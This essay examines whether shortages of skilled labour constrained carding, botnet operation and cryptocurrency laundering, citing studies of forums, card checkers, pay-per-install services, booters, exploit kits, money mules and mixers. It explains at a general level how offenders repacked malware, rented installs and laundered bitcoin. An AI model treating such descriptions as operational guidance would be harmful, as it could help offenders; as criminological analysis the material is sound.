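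Darkode, an English-language forum that ran from 2008 to 2015, tried to keep cheats out. A new member normally needed a sponsor, and existing members discussed each application. Members still had disputes. Lusthaus and a colleague examined 160 complaints, 35 of which accused a seller of taking the money and delivering nothing. The administrators banned the accused in 12.5 percent of cases and made them pay compensation in 9.4 percent. Most of the rest had no clear outcome. Half of the losses were $300 or less, and few complaints involved senior members. Darkode may therefore have protected its best-connected members fairly well, while newcomers still paid something like the ripper tax.

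Most carding forums, however, lacked reputation systems as elaborate as those of lawful markets, according to *Underground abraCARDabra*, a Bentham's Gaze summary of research on the forums. Cheats also learned to exploit introductions. Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* describes a cheat who vouches for an accomplice to a victim, after which the two cheats disappear with the victim's money.

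Police infiltration damaged trust more than rippers did. In the mid-2000s, the FBI agent Keith Mularski joined DarkMarket, a successor to Shadowcrew, under a false name and became an administrator. After the arrests, Lusthaus writes, many experienced offenders retreated into small groups. Some worked with people they knew in person, whom they could identify, find at home and threaten if necessary. These groups were safer, but each had fewer specialists to choose from, even if none had left the trade.

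### Tools that a few people built

Carders could buy much of their equipment from ordinary suppliers. Card writers already existed because lawful businesses also write data to magnetic stripes. But the trade needed its own software to test and sell cards, and very few people supplied it.

The leading service for checking stolen cards was Try2Check. Prosecutors allege that a Russian, Denis Kulkov, created it in 2005, and the U.S. Secret Service says it processed at least tens of millions of card numbers a year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cybercriminal Network Fueling Global Stolen Credit Card Trade Dismantled*, it made tens of millions of dollars before authorities shut it down in May 2023. Try2Check also eased distrust between card shops and their buyers. Krebs on Security (2023) explains that many established shops refunded buyers for dead cards, and that the larger ones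 steered customers to their own branded version of Try2Check to reduce arguments over which cards were dead.

A buyer at such a shop no longer had to judge each thief's honesty. *Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) analysed four years of records that a hacker stole from BriansClub, one of the large shops. The shop had listed more than 19 million different cards and taken in close to $104 million. These were actual sales, which the chat studies could not observe. They show that strangers did later buy stolen cards on a very large scale, though Herley and Florêncio may well have been right about open chat channels in 2009.

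The checker, which had one alleged creator, may have operated for 18 years because the trade needed only one, as carders had good reason to use the checker whose results everyone else accepted. This is a simpler explanation than a shortage of programmers willing to build one. If it is right, even a severe shortage of programmers would have limited carding very little once the checker existed.

### Ripper.cc and the missing programmers

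The most direct report of a shortage concerns a tool against cheating. In mid-2015, members of the Russian-language forum Exploit began to discuss a shared database of rippers. An older database, kidala.info, had existed since 2005, but users complained that rippers could pay to have their entries removed. The new site, Ripper.cc, would also offer add-ons for web browsers and for the chat program that many offenders used, which would highlight known rippers' names wherever they appeared.

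ReliaQuest's *Innovation in the Underworld Reducing the Risk of Ripper Fraud* reports that the founders had trouble recruiting programmers. In ITPro's *The Dark Web's battle against a digital skills shortage*, a researcher at the security company Digital Shadows said the founders postponed one of the add-ons because they could not find enough developers. But the site came online in June 2016, about a year after the first discussions, and soon held close to 1,000 profiles. Vice's *Ripper Yelp for Cybercrime Wants to Help Hackers Avoid Getting Scammed* later counted more than 1,200 profiles and described working add-ons for two browsers and a chat program.

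So a lack of coders delayed Ripper.cc by months at most, and the delay is weak evidence of a shortage of rare skills, because many web developers could write a browser add-on. The founders needed one willing to work for criminals, on a project that had not settled how it would make money and planned to rely on advertising for income at first. A better-funded project might have filled the post at once.

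Distrust also made the product harder to sell, and good programming alone would not have overcome it. Prospective users asked how the site would earn its money, since an add-on could spy on them and the owners could take bribes to change entries. The founders promised to publish the source code and to have administrators from four well-known forums help settle disputes.

### Courses and apprentices

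Criminals can also deal with a shortage of skill by teaching. Experienced carders wrote tutorials, and *Deviating from the cybercriminal script* (van Hardeveld, 2018) uses a sample of them to map how a carder was supposed to work. The process has six stages: getting to know the underground, protecting one's identity, buying card details, choosing where to use them, cashing out, and looking after one's security and reputation afterwards. Carders who follow it buy the stolen data, so they do not need to know how to break into a computer. Much of the process concerns avoiding the police and other criminals.

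Such lessons shorten a beginner's training only if the teacher knows the trade and has a reason to share it. Herley and Florêncio compare the sellers of kits and tutorials to the merchants of the Klondike gold rush. More than 100,000 people set out for the goldfields after 1897, and fewer than 4,000 found any gold. The fields yielded about $50 million, while merchants in Seattle alone sold prospectors over $25 million in goods. A carder who sells lessons gets the fee even if the student earns nothing, but also creates a competitor. If carding had been as easy and profitable as the advertisements claimed, fewer people would have taught it.

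Students also cannot judge the quality of the course they are buying, because they know the least about the subject. Those who learned the material still made mistakes. Van Hardeveld interviewed police officers, bankers and card issuers, and the weaknesses he discusses include overconfidence, laziness, and trust in the wrong people and tool suppliers.

Some groups trained or tested recruits themselves. ITPro describes anonymous Skype interviews followed by a three-month probation. Probation lets a group see whether a recruit is competent and whether he steals from his partners, which a tutorial can't do. It also takes up experienced members' time, so a small group can't take on many recruits at once. The same article describes forums crowded with unskilled users while groups searched for people who knew cryptology or had worked inside a particular company. Tutorials could produce more buyers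 of stolen cards but were unlikely to produce many of those specialists.

### What the chip did

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every swipe, so a thief can copy it with an inexpensive device and make a card that works. A chip produces a new code for each payment, using a secret that never leaves the chip. Making a working copy of a properly designed chip would take skills that almost no carder has, and that possibly nobody has.

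NYU's *Chips vs. Strip* (2020) reports that chips greatly reduced fraud in other parts of the world, but that fraud persisted in the United States, partly because banks and merchants were slow to adopt them. The stock at BriansClub fits this account. About 97 percent of it was magnetic stripe data, the kind that counterfeiters need. NYU Tandon's *Tandon team shines light on roiling market for stolen debit and credit cards* reports that in the last two years of the records, 85 percent of the stripe data came from chip cards that their owners had swiped.

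Counterfeiting persisted where shops still accepted the magnetic stripe, which suggests that the chip did more to limit it than any shortage of carders. Carders everywhere could use the same forums, checkers and tutorials, so if a lack of skilled people had been the main limit, it should have held back counterfeiting of American and European cards about equally. The comparison is rough, because countries also differ in how many cards people carry and how well their banks detect fraud. Yearly counterfeit losses for each country, before and after the switch to chips, would settle much of the question.

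The chip worked partly by creating a shortage of skill. It turned a job that a beginner could do with bought equipment into one that hardly anyone could do, and more tutorials on the old method would not have helped. Offenders could still use stolen numbers online, where no card reader checks the chip, but Aliapoulios and colleagues found that the supply of stolen data suited to online purchases was limited. They thought that this, together with wider use of chips in the United States, could cut the shop's income. More people able to steal from online merchants would have eased that limit, so this part of the trade may have lacked specialists, although better security at the merchants would also have kept the supply low.

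## Botnets from the mid-2000s: one author's work sold to thousands

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls, usually without the owners noticing. The operator can use it to send spam, steal passwords, or overload a website in a denial-of-service attack. Botnets are a better test than carding of whether criminals were short of programmers, because anyone who wanted a botnet originally had to build it, while carders could share one card checker that somebody else ran.

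### The jobs in a botnet

Somebody has to write the malware, the program that infects each computer and then waits for commands. Writing it is hard, but one author can do it for everyone, because the program is free to copy.

Somebody also has to keep the malware hidden. Antivirus software can recognise a known file by its fingerprint, so operators "repack" the file, which changes the fingerprint but not how the program works. Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, found that in August 2010 operators repacked the average malware family at least once every 11 days, and one fake antivirus product more than twice a day. Few operators needed to understand repacking, since other suppliers sold programs that did it. One distributor had automated it completely. The researchers requested its software 27 times in a row and received 27 working copies, each with a different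 fingerprint.

The third job is running the servers that send the botnet its orders. The operator has to rent them, move when a hosting company evicts the botnet, and find new computers to infect as owners clean theirs. Collier, Clayton and colleagues compare this to a system administrator's work in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*. Many of the people who do it don't understand the systems they maintain, and they rely on rules of thumb learned from one another. The work takes less skill than writing malware, but it never ends, and an operator can't reuse one week's maintenance the next week.

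### From private code to rented attacks

The first packages were kits, which let a buyer assemble a botnet without writing the malware. The best known was Zeus, which appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. It stole passwords and altered what victims saw on their bank's website. Within about three years it had become one of the most common infections in the world, and many separate botnets ran on it. In the spring of 2010 the security company FireEye ranked Zeus, also called Zbot, third among the malware families on the networks it monitored.

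A Zeus buyer still needed a configuration file for each bank, which specified how to recognise the bank's site and what to collect. The buyer had to write this file or find someone who would, and also had to get the malware onto other people's computers.

Pay-per-install services solved the second problem. A client paid the service to install a program on a given number of computers. Many services relied on partners, called affiliates, to infect the computers, and paid them for each one that ran the service's downloader, a small program that fetched whatever the clients wanted installed. Some affiliates were probably botnet operators earning extra money from computers they already controlled.

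A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most popular countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. An operator who lost a botnet of 10,000 American computers could replace it for $1,000 to $1,800, with no skill at infecting computers. Caballero and colleagues conclude that operators could afford to start again from nothing after a police operation.

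To see who used these services, the researchers wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four of them. Between August 2010 and February 2011, these programs collected more than a million files, 9,153 of them distinct. The files included 12 of the 20 malware families on FireEye's list of the most common malware, so at least those 12 relied at least partly on hired distribution. The true share may be higher, because other pay-per-install services existed and the researchers could not match three of the names on the list to a specific family.

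Clients did not get exclusive use of the computers they paid for. When the researchers ran one downloader in a controlled setting, it led to at least ten other malicious programs in under ten minutes, including the downloaders of a rival service. Each extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean the computer. Clients had no good way to check what else a service had installed, much as buyers of stolen cards could not tell how many others had bought the same number.

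The same business model later grew larger outside the malware trade. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* estimates that commercial networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. These networks mostly spread software such as advertising injectors and browser hijackers, and their clients paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation.

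Booters removed the need to own a botnet. A booter is a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, typically $10 to $20 a month. The customer enters a target, and the booter attacks it either with a botnet or by bouncing traffic off other people's badly configured servers. Previously, such attacks were carried out by small groups, or by political protesters who all pointed their own computers at one site. Booters turned them into a mass product, and many customers were online gamers who wanted to knock an opponent's home connection offline.

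One booter, vDOS, had tens of thousands of registered users and had carried out more than 150,000 attacks when its database leaked in 2016. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that two men in Israel ran it with some help from the United States, and that it had earned more than $600,000 in two years. Few of its customers were established criminals who had been waiting for a programmer, although their numbers resemble the rush of novices that the labour explanation predicts. Most probably hadn't thought of attacking anyone until they could buy an attack cheaply from a website.

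### Two leaks of source code

Anyone who has a program's source code, its human-readable form, can copy the program for free, and people with some skill can change it. When an author's code leaks, other offenders no longer depend on that author, so the two best-known leaks show how much that dependence had limited them.

The Zeus source code became public in 2011. According to Collier and colleagues, this ended the market for Zeus itself, since nobody had to pay thousands of dollars for it any more. Customers who could not set up the free program instead paid a monthly fee to someone of moderate skill, who configured and maintained it for them.

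Later prices show how far the code's value had fallen. *Plug and Prey?*, the 2018 study of online anonymous markets, found Zeus source code, tutorials and ready-to-run Zeus botnets among the most popular botnet listings between 2011 and 2017. The median price in the botnet category was $14.73. The comparison with the earlier price of several thousand dollars is loose, because the category also included control servers and denial-of-service attacks, and the most valuable goods were probably sold elsewhere. Still, price was unlikely to stop an offender who wanted Zeus after 2011.

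Zeus was already so common in 2010 that the leak probably did not bring banking malware to ordinary offenders. Its author had made the skill widely available by selling the malware years before anyone could get it for free.

Mirai was a botnet of internet-connected devices with security flaws or with weak or factory-set passwords. In September 2016 it attacked Krebs's website with what was then reported as the largest denial-of-service attack on record. According to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), the source code appeared on HackForums, a large English-language forum, on 30 September, apparently because its author feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. On 21 October, a Mirai botnet launched an even larger attack on Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, causing outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix.

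The Dyn attack came only three weeks after the leak, but it does not prove on its own that the leak enabled new people to launch attacks of this size, because the original botnet had already been capable of a record attack. The casual way people came to treat having a Mirai botnet is better evidence. One member of a cybercrime chat channel wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it".

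The leak's effect on the total number of attacks is harder to establish. Weekly counts of one common type of attack rose steadily through 2017 and 2018, but they are poor evidence of Mirai's effect. They cover attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, while a botnet like Mirai mainly sends traffic straight to the victim. The same counts had dropped by 30 percent from late October 2016, when HackForums closed its section for booters. That closure was the culmination of a series of events that included the leak and the attack on Dyn, so Mirai may have indirectly reduced these attacks for a while.

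### The arrest of Blackhole's author

An exploit kit installs malware on a person's computer when they visit a web page, using flaws in their browser or other software. In 2013 the leading kits were Blackhole and the related but more expensive Cool. That October, Russian authorities arrested a man who called himself Paunch and was suspected of creating and distributing Blackhole.

By mid-2014 the number of active exploit kits had fallen by 87 percent, according to Cisco (2014), which sells network security equipment. Rival kits such as Fiesta and Neutrino became more active, but none had replaced Blackhole as the clear leader. According to CIO's *Cisco Blackhole arrest cuts exploit kit traffic*, many other kits had been based on Blackhole, and activity around them also died down.

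This is the best evidence in the history of botnets that a whole trade depended on one person. For at least eight months, nobody fully replaced him. An exploit kit needs constant updates because software companies keep fixing the flaws it uses. Cisco describes Blackhole and Cool as the best maintained and most widely used kits. Copies that customers still had would have worked on fewer computers every month. Leaked copies of Zeus also became outdated, but many people could modify them.

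The 87 percent figure is one company's count of kits in use, though, and does not measure how many computers they infected. A few surviving kits may have been used more than before. Cisco also saw more attackers choosing kits aimed at particular industries or users, which would lower the count without reducing the harm as much. The arrest may also have frightened other authors and customers. The remaining attackers did not have to invent a new method, since attacks on Java, which was widely installed, made up 91 percent of the signs of compromise that Cisco recorded in November 2013 and 93 percent in May 2014.

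### Police action against booters

The data on booters is much better, because researchers can count attacks as they happen. Collier, Thomas and their colleagues used decoy servers that looked suitable for bouncing traffic. When a booter tried to use one, the decoy recorded the intended victim. The researchers then modelled how many attacks to expect each week, allowing for growth, the time of year and school holidays, and looked for periods when the actual number was well below the expected one.

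They found five such periods between June 2016 and April 2019. The table adds two later operations, which *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied with similar data.

| Event | What offenders lost | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | A place to advertise and compare booters | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court gives a teenager a suspended sentence over vDOS, December 2017 | No booter | 24% | 3 weeks |
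| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | The largest booter and its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences a Mirai author, October 2018 | No booter | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | Seven working booters and three operators | 32% | 10 weeks |
| International operation, December 2022 | 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
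| Second wave, May 2023 | 13 web addresses | Little or none | None clear |

The longest drop in booter attacks followed the closure of a forum section, which made booters harder to find but removed no operators or servers. Two other drops followed court cases that took no booter offline. The arrest of vDOS's two alleged operators in September 2016 did not coincide with any of the five drops. If booters had depended on a few irreplaceable people, attacks should have fallen most when police arrested those people.

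One or two of the matches could be coincidences, because the researchers identified the drops first and then looked for events to explain them, with about a dozen candidates in under three years. They doubt that news of court cases has any consistent effect, and other events in October 2018 may account for the 40 percent drop. The evidence for the larger operations is more convincing because attacks changed differently in different countries. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably because offenders took revenge on the Dutch police who had led it.

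Over half of the sites that police seized in December 2022 returned, after a median of one day. All of those seized in May 2023 came back, after a median of two days. The operators evidently still had their software and knew how to set it up again. Even a newcomer could have found the software, because the source code of many booters had leaked. The operators could not win back their customers so easily. Vu and colleagues found that the new web addresses drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, despite closely resembling them.

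Yet the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that the two major booters survived both waves and kept up a steady business. Customers could therefore still buy attacks. Recovery had taken longer after the FBI operation of December 2018, when police closed two of the three leading booters. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market, and attacks began to grow again the following March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

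An advertising campaign is further evidence that demand mattered more than skilled labour. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while the campaign ran, even though no booter operator had lost staff. Attacks on American targets kept rising during that time, and growth in Britain resumed soon after the campaign ended.

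Blackhole's customers seem to have depended on its one author far more than booters' customers depended on almost any one person. The most likely reason is that the difficult part of a booter already existed in many copies, whereas an exploit kit needed new expert work every few weeks. This affects what police can gain from an arrest. Caballero and colleagues recommended going after the people who ran pay-per-install services rather than the services, which others could easily rebuild. Collier and colleagues argue that arresting leading figures achieves little in these markets, because deputies and competitors are ready to take over. Both could be right, depending on how much of the work is not yet available ready-made.

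### "Knowing what to buy"

By the mid-2010s, an offender could apparently buy every part of a cybercrime. *Plug and Prey?* tested this using about 44,000 listings outside the drug trade and over 564,000 transactions on eight online markets, from the original Silk Road in 2011 to AlphaBay in 2017. Like Hansa, these were sites where strangers traded under false names, mostly in drugs.

The study starts from the economics of whether a firm makes something or buys it. The choice depends partly on how specific the product is to one buyer, which economists write as k. If k is zero, one supplier's product is as good as another's, and strangers can trade it in a single deal. If k is above zero, one side must invest in work that has little value to anyone else, so the two sides need safeguards, such as a contract or a trusted circle, or the buyer must do the work in-house. Anonymous markets suit products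 with a k of zero, so whatever offenders have fully packaged should be on sale there.

Buyers of such goods replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy", in the study's phrase. A person who wants to run a banking fraud still has to know that it takes malware, a way to spread it, and a way to get the money out, and has to choose products that work together and sellers who deliver.

The researchers divided eight common criminal business models into 13 components and searched for each. The revenue in the table below is a minimum, because they counted a sale only when a buyer left a review.

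| Component | Listings | Sellers | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | 293 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | 216 | $97,000 |
| Phone accounts and numbers | 261 | 148 | $75,000 |
| Malware | 310 | 162 | $58,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | 79 | $47,000 |
| Exploits | 115 | 75 | $18,000 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | 65 | $16,000 |
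| Malicious phone apps | 144 | 75 | $13,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | $1,000 |
| Malicious JavaScript, web injects, customer support | None found | None found | None found |

Cash-out brought in 93 percent of the money. The best-selling cash-out listings offered guides to making money and card numbers, some of them computer-generated and never issued by any bank. A buyer of stolen card details still has to turn them into cash, so the 93 percent figure does not mean that offenders could easily hire a launderer.

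The five kinds of attack software (malware, botnets, exploits, remote access tools and phone apps) earned about $151,000 in total over six years. Guides and tutorials, which the study counted separately as consumer goods, earned $2.6 million, or 17 times as much. Many people on these markets evidently wanted to learn how to make money from crime, but very few bought the tools to do it. As with the carding tutorials, selling guides may have been a safer business than committing the crimes they taught.

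Buyers could not find web injects or customer support. Web injects are pieces of code that alter a bank's page on the victim's screen, so each has to fit a particular bank. Customer support means helping victims through a payment, which can determine whether a ransomware attacker gets paid. Both need adjustment or continuing contact, which a one-time sale between strangers does not provide. In the phone category, sellers offered lines and lists of numbers, but nobody to call the victims and deceive them. Even where products existed, the choice was narrow. The malware on sale was largely two brands of ransomware, and the exploits were common ones with a median price of about $5.

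The study found that sales of ransomware parts grew only slowly, even though the FBI put ransomware's earnings at over $1 billion in 2016 and the main parts of an operation seemed to be for sale. The researchers infer that something else still kept out newcomers, who would otherwise have rushed to buy the parts.

That inference holds only if newcomers would shop on these markets. Booters sell subscriptions through their own websites, pay-per-install services recruit affiliates on specialist forums, and Russian-speaking offenders have their own forums. According to police, one young Briton made $385,000 from his booter, more than twice what all the attack software on the eight markets earned. Low sales on anonymous markets may therefore mean only that the trade happened elsewhere. It is harder to explain the missing components this way, because at least a few of the 5,552 sellers would probably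 have tried to sell customer support if strangers could have sold it as easily as card numbers.

### A shortage of people willing to do dull work

Packaging saved customers a great deal of work, but much of that work passed to the people who ran the services. Collier, Clayton and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who helped run booters, and searched posts from forums and chat channels. They found that the interviewees spent most of their time keeping servers running, replacing those that hosting companies had shut down, and answering customers who could not use the website. The largest booters had dozens of servers. Forums had a similar problem, with moderators reading vast numbers of posts by hand, often for nothing or for around $20 a month.

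At first the routine could be part of the appeal. One booter provider said he could sit in his chair, smoke marijuana and still make money. But the work taught people little and earned them no respect as hackers, since customers noticed them only when something broke. Another provider said that after almost a year he had "lost all motivation". Marcus Hutchins, who later turned to legitimate security work, gave up his botnets and hosting service within a year because he found the work boring and the customers whiny. He started writing malware instead, which he enjoyed far more.

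As a result, few competent people were willing to manage a booter's servers, although the job needed only moderate skill. In Becker's inequality, tedium lowers the value of a successful crime, and people with administrative skills could earn a legal salary for much the same work. Better tools might have helped, but many groups lacked the skill to automate their chores.

When a server manager left, even with no police involved, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and most of its customers. This suggests that individual booters depended on a few people. The market as a whole depended on them much less. *Booting the Booters* found that when some services failed, as in March 2018, others often took over their attacks and the total number of attacks stayed about the same.

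A departure at one of the large services could do more damage, because many smaller services resold attacks from the large ones. One provider said 70 percent of his attack power came from other sites. When Webstresser closed, several small booters disappeared too, presumably because they had been selling its attacks under their own names.

Collier and colleagues therefore suggest that police should try to make the work even more boring. Each takedown forces administrators to find a new host, move the site and placate customers again, and some will eventually give up. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 is mixed. Some operators left the market, but many others had their sites back within a day or two.

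## Cryptocurrency laundering from 2011: a shortage of trusted launderers

Botnets let offenders steal bank passwords in bulk, but they still had to get the money out of the accounts. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, began to look like a way around that step in about 2011, when its users began regularly making more than a thousand transactions a day.

### Many passwords, few mules

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, trace the older difficulty to a consumer protection rule, the US Federal Reserve's Regulation E, which limits a customer's losses from electronic fraud to $50. Many banks go further and refund everything. If such a bank also let anyone with a password send money irreversibly to an untraceable account, any dishonest customer could send money to himself, blame a thief and collect a refund. A bank that promises refunds therefore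 has to be able to reverse every transfer that takes only a password.

Thieves got around this with money mules. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who believes a foreign firm has hired him to handle payments. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad, showing identification and signing for the transfer, so he can't deny having sent it. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has then lost $8,100, the amount the thief gained. If he can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

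Brian Krebs, cited by Florêncio and Herley, estimated that most mules handled one transfer. Researchers watched a single botnet, Torpig, collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Using a year's worth would have taken about 303,000 mules at one transfer each. Cisco's security report for 2010 put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by Florêncio and Herley, had called mule recruitment the true bottleneck in online fraud.

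Prices also suggested a shortage of launderers. Sellers offered stolen bank logins for 5 percent of the account balance or less, which left at least 95 percent for whoever could empty the account. But these were asking prices in the open chat channels where cheating was common, and many of the logins were probably useless.

More mules would not have made all those passwords valuable, because banks also caught a lot of fraud. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations, taken from Krebs's reporting, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. They accept that fraud detection is as good a candidate for the bottleneck as mule recruitment.

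A mule needs a bank account but no specialist skill and little experience of fraud, and banks and police soon make each mule unusable. Recruiters could not copy mules the way malware authors copied programs, so some brought people in from abroad. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas and opened bank accounts with fake passports. In Europe, recruiters sometimes bought mules' plane tickets with stolen cards.

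### Payments that nobody can reverse

Bitcoin removed the need for a mule wherever an offender could get the victim to pay in bitcoin. No bank handles the payment, nobody can reverse it, and anyone can create an address to receive money without giving a name. A company that pays a ransom in bitcoin makes the irreversible transfer itself.

Offenders seem to have valued the finality of cryptocurrency payments more than anonymity. For *Cyber 9/11 Will Not Take Place*, Butler read 16,405 posts about cryptocurrency from underground and dark net forums and concluded that finality was its main attraction. Many posters complained about ordinary payment companies, which can freeze an account or return a buyer's money. PayPal came up in 3,325 posts, whereas "anonymous" appeared in 776 and "anonymity" in 396. Butler calls these counts crude, and a person can mention PayPal for many reasons.

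Even so, extortionists took years to switch. Butler's *Criminal use of cryptocurrencies* cites a study of ransomware seen between 2006 and 2014, in which under 3 percent used Bitcoin and about 88 percent demanded prepaid vouchers. The Bitcoin share is low partly because Bitcoin did not exist for the first years of the study. By 2018, other researchers found that nearly all the ransomware families they observed asked for bitcoin. A lack of programmers is unlikely to explain the delay, because accepting bitcoin takes very little skill. It is more likely that extortionists waited because vouchers already worked and victims had to be able to buy bitcoin.

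Two things made large sums hard to spend. Bitcoin records every payment on a public ledger, the blockchain, so investigators can follow stolen coins from address to address years later. The addresses carry no names, but most people who want dollars or euros must eventually use an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. As governments began to regulate exchanges the way they regulate banks, exchanges had to ask customers who they were and where their coins came from, so an offender with a large sum again needed an account in a believable name.

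### Early warnings and later counts

The FBI first assessed Bitcoin in a confidential report from April 2012, quoted in Hoffberger's *Leaked FBI report points to fears of Bitcoin's expansion*. The bureau expected cybercriminals to treat Bitcoin as another payment option alongside older services such as WebMoney, which they had "little reason to abandon". It thought Bitcoin might also attract money launderers if it became stable and popular. According to Digital Transactions, the bureau based its conclusions on cases involving e-Gold and WebMoney, not on Bitcoin activity.

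Later warnings were blunter. In July 2018 Jerome Powell, chairman of the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress that cryptocurrencies were great for hiding or laundering money. Comparing such statements with actual use requires separate estimates of how much of Bitcoin's use is criminal and how much criminal money goes through cryptocurrency. Butler collected several of each. Two news summaries, Finextra's *Cash remains king for money laundering* and eucrim's *Europol Report on Criminal Use of Cryptocurrencies*, add findings by Europol, the European Union's police agency.

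| Date | Estimate by | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | US Drug Enforcement Administration | About 90% of bitcoin transactions were linked to crime | Butler |
| 2018 | Same agency | 10% were | Butler |
| 2019 | A blockchain-analysis company | 0.5% were, counting dark net spending | Butler |
| 2015 | Europol | Laundering methods were still "overwhelmingly traditional" | Finextra |
| 2018 | Head of Europol | About 4% of the £100 billion laundered in Europe went through cryptocurrency | Butler |
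| 2022 | Europol | Criminal use was still small compared with cash | eucrim |

The first three figures fell mainly because speculators bought bitcoin in large numbers. Butler points out that the dollar value of criminal use rose over the same period. Foley, Karlsen and Putnins, in *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin*, attribute 46 percent of bitcoin transactions, worth around $76 billion a year, to illegal activity. This is far more than the company found, partly because it counted only money spent on the dark net.

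The last three figures are better evidence about the adoption lag. If the head of Europol was roughly right, about £4 billion of Europe's £100 billion in criminal money went through cryptocurrency nine years after Bitcoin's launch. The proportion is uncertain because laundered cash is hard to measure. Europol's explanation, in a 2017 report that Butler quotes, was that established launderers probably preferred the methods they had long used. Cash was easy to exchange and hard to trace. If so, most launderers stayed away from Bitcoin because they had little to gain from it, and more technical help would not have changed their minds.

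### Five mixers, two of which paid

Some offenders wanted to launder bitcoin, and services appeared to help them. A mixer takes coins from many customers and repays each with other customers' coins, minus a fee, to break the trail on the blockchain. The operator supplies the software, and the customer only has to send the coins. Butler summarises an analysis by the company Elliptic that traced half a million bitcoins from 102 illicit sources between 2013 and 2016. About 45 percent went to exchanges, and roughly a quarter each went to mixers and gambling sites.

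In *Bitcoin money laundering* (2018), van Wegberg and colleagues tested whether a beginner could rely on such services. The paper is also a chapter of van Wegberg's dissertation, *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (2020). In May 2015, the researchers bought bitcoin legally and sent 0.5 or 1 bitcoin to each of five mixers on the dark net. They chose mixers with different fees and reviews, including some that reviewers had called frauds. They counted a mixer as successful if it returned the money and a public website found no link between the coins sent and the coins received.

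| Mixer | Verdict of reviewers | Advertised fee | Bitcoin sent | Bitcoin returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5–3.5% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Caution | 2% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Scam | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Verified | 1–3% | 0.5 | 0.493 |
| 5 | Verified | 1–2.5% | 0.5 | 0.498 |

The researchers lost 2.5 of their 3.5 bitcoins to three dishonest mixers. The blockchain showed that two of these, mixers 1 and 2, combined their takings 12 days later, which suggests that one operator ran both. Mixer 4 kept about 1.4 percent, within its advertised range, and mixer 5 kept about 0.5 percent, less than it had advertised. The website found no link for either, but its check was free and simple, and a well-equipped investigator might have found one.

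The researchers then tried to spend the mixed coins. They report that all but one of the exchange services paid out, although their results table lists only four services. The successful ones charged 0.25 to 10 percent, and one charged another $50 on top. The cheapest was an ordinary Dutch exchange, which paid into a bank account and so recorded the customer's identity. The researchers also spent some of the coins on sushi from a food delivery site.

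Van Wegberg puts the total cost of such a scheme at no more than 15 percent, compared with nearly 50 percent for many other laundering methods. This assumes that customers can avoid dishonest services by reading reviews. That would have worked in this test, but with only five mixers, this could be luck, and an operator can earn good reviews and then steal a large deposit. The sums were also small, with the exchange services paying out between $52 and $197 each, and van Wegberg warns that intermediaries may block payments above $5,000 or $10,000.

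An offender laundering a few hundred dollars in 2015 needed no programming skill and little money. The difficult part was finding an operator who would return the coins. Someone laundering ten million dollars faced the same problem with far more at stake, and could not get the money out through services that handled a few hundred dollars at a time.

### The Bitfinex thief

In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein, a technology entrepreneur, broke into the exchange Bitfinex and transferred 119,754 bitcoins, worth about $71 million at the time, to himself. The US Department of Justice's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2024) describes how he deleted log files to hide the break-in and then enlisted his wife, Heather Morgan, to help launder the coins.

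He had technical skill. He wrote or obtained programs that made thousands of small transfers, sent coins through dark net markets and mixers, and exchanged them for other cryptocurrencies to break the trail. Cryptonewz (2024) reports that, according to prosecutors, investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had never seen more complicated laundering. Yet he had moved about 21 percent of the stolen bitcoins by the end of January 2022, five and a half years after the theft, when the government seized his main wallet. It still held 94,636 bitcoins, by then worth $3.6 billion.

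*Statement of Facts* (Janczewski, 2022), an IRS agent's sworn account of the investigation, shows that the couple had trouble when exchanges checked their accounts. Early in 2017, one exchange asked the supposed owners of seven accounts, which were in other people's names, to prove who they were. Nobody replied, and the exchange froze the accounts, which held over $186,000. At another exchange, the supposed owner of an account said the money came from investments. Employees asked for a bank or investment statement, got no reply, and froze about $155,000.

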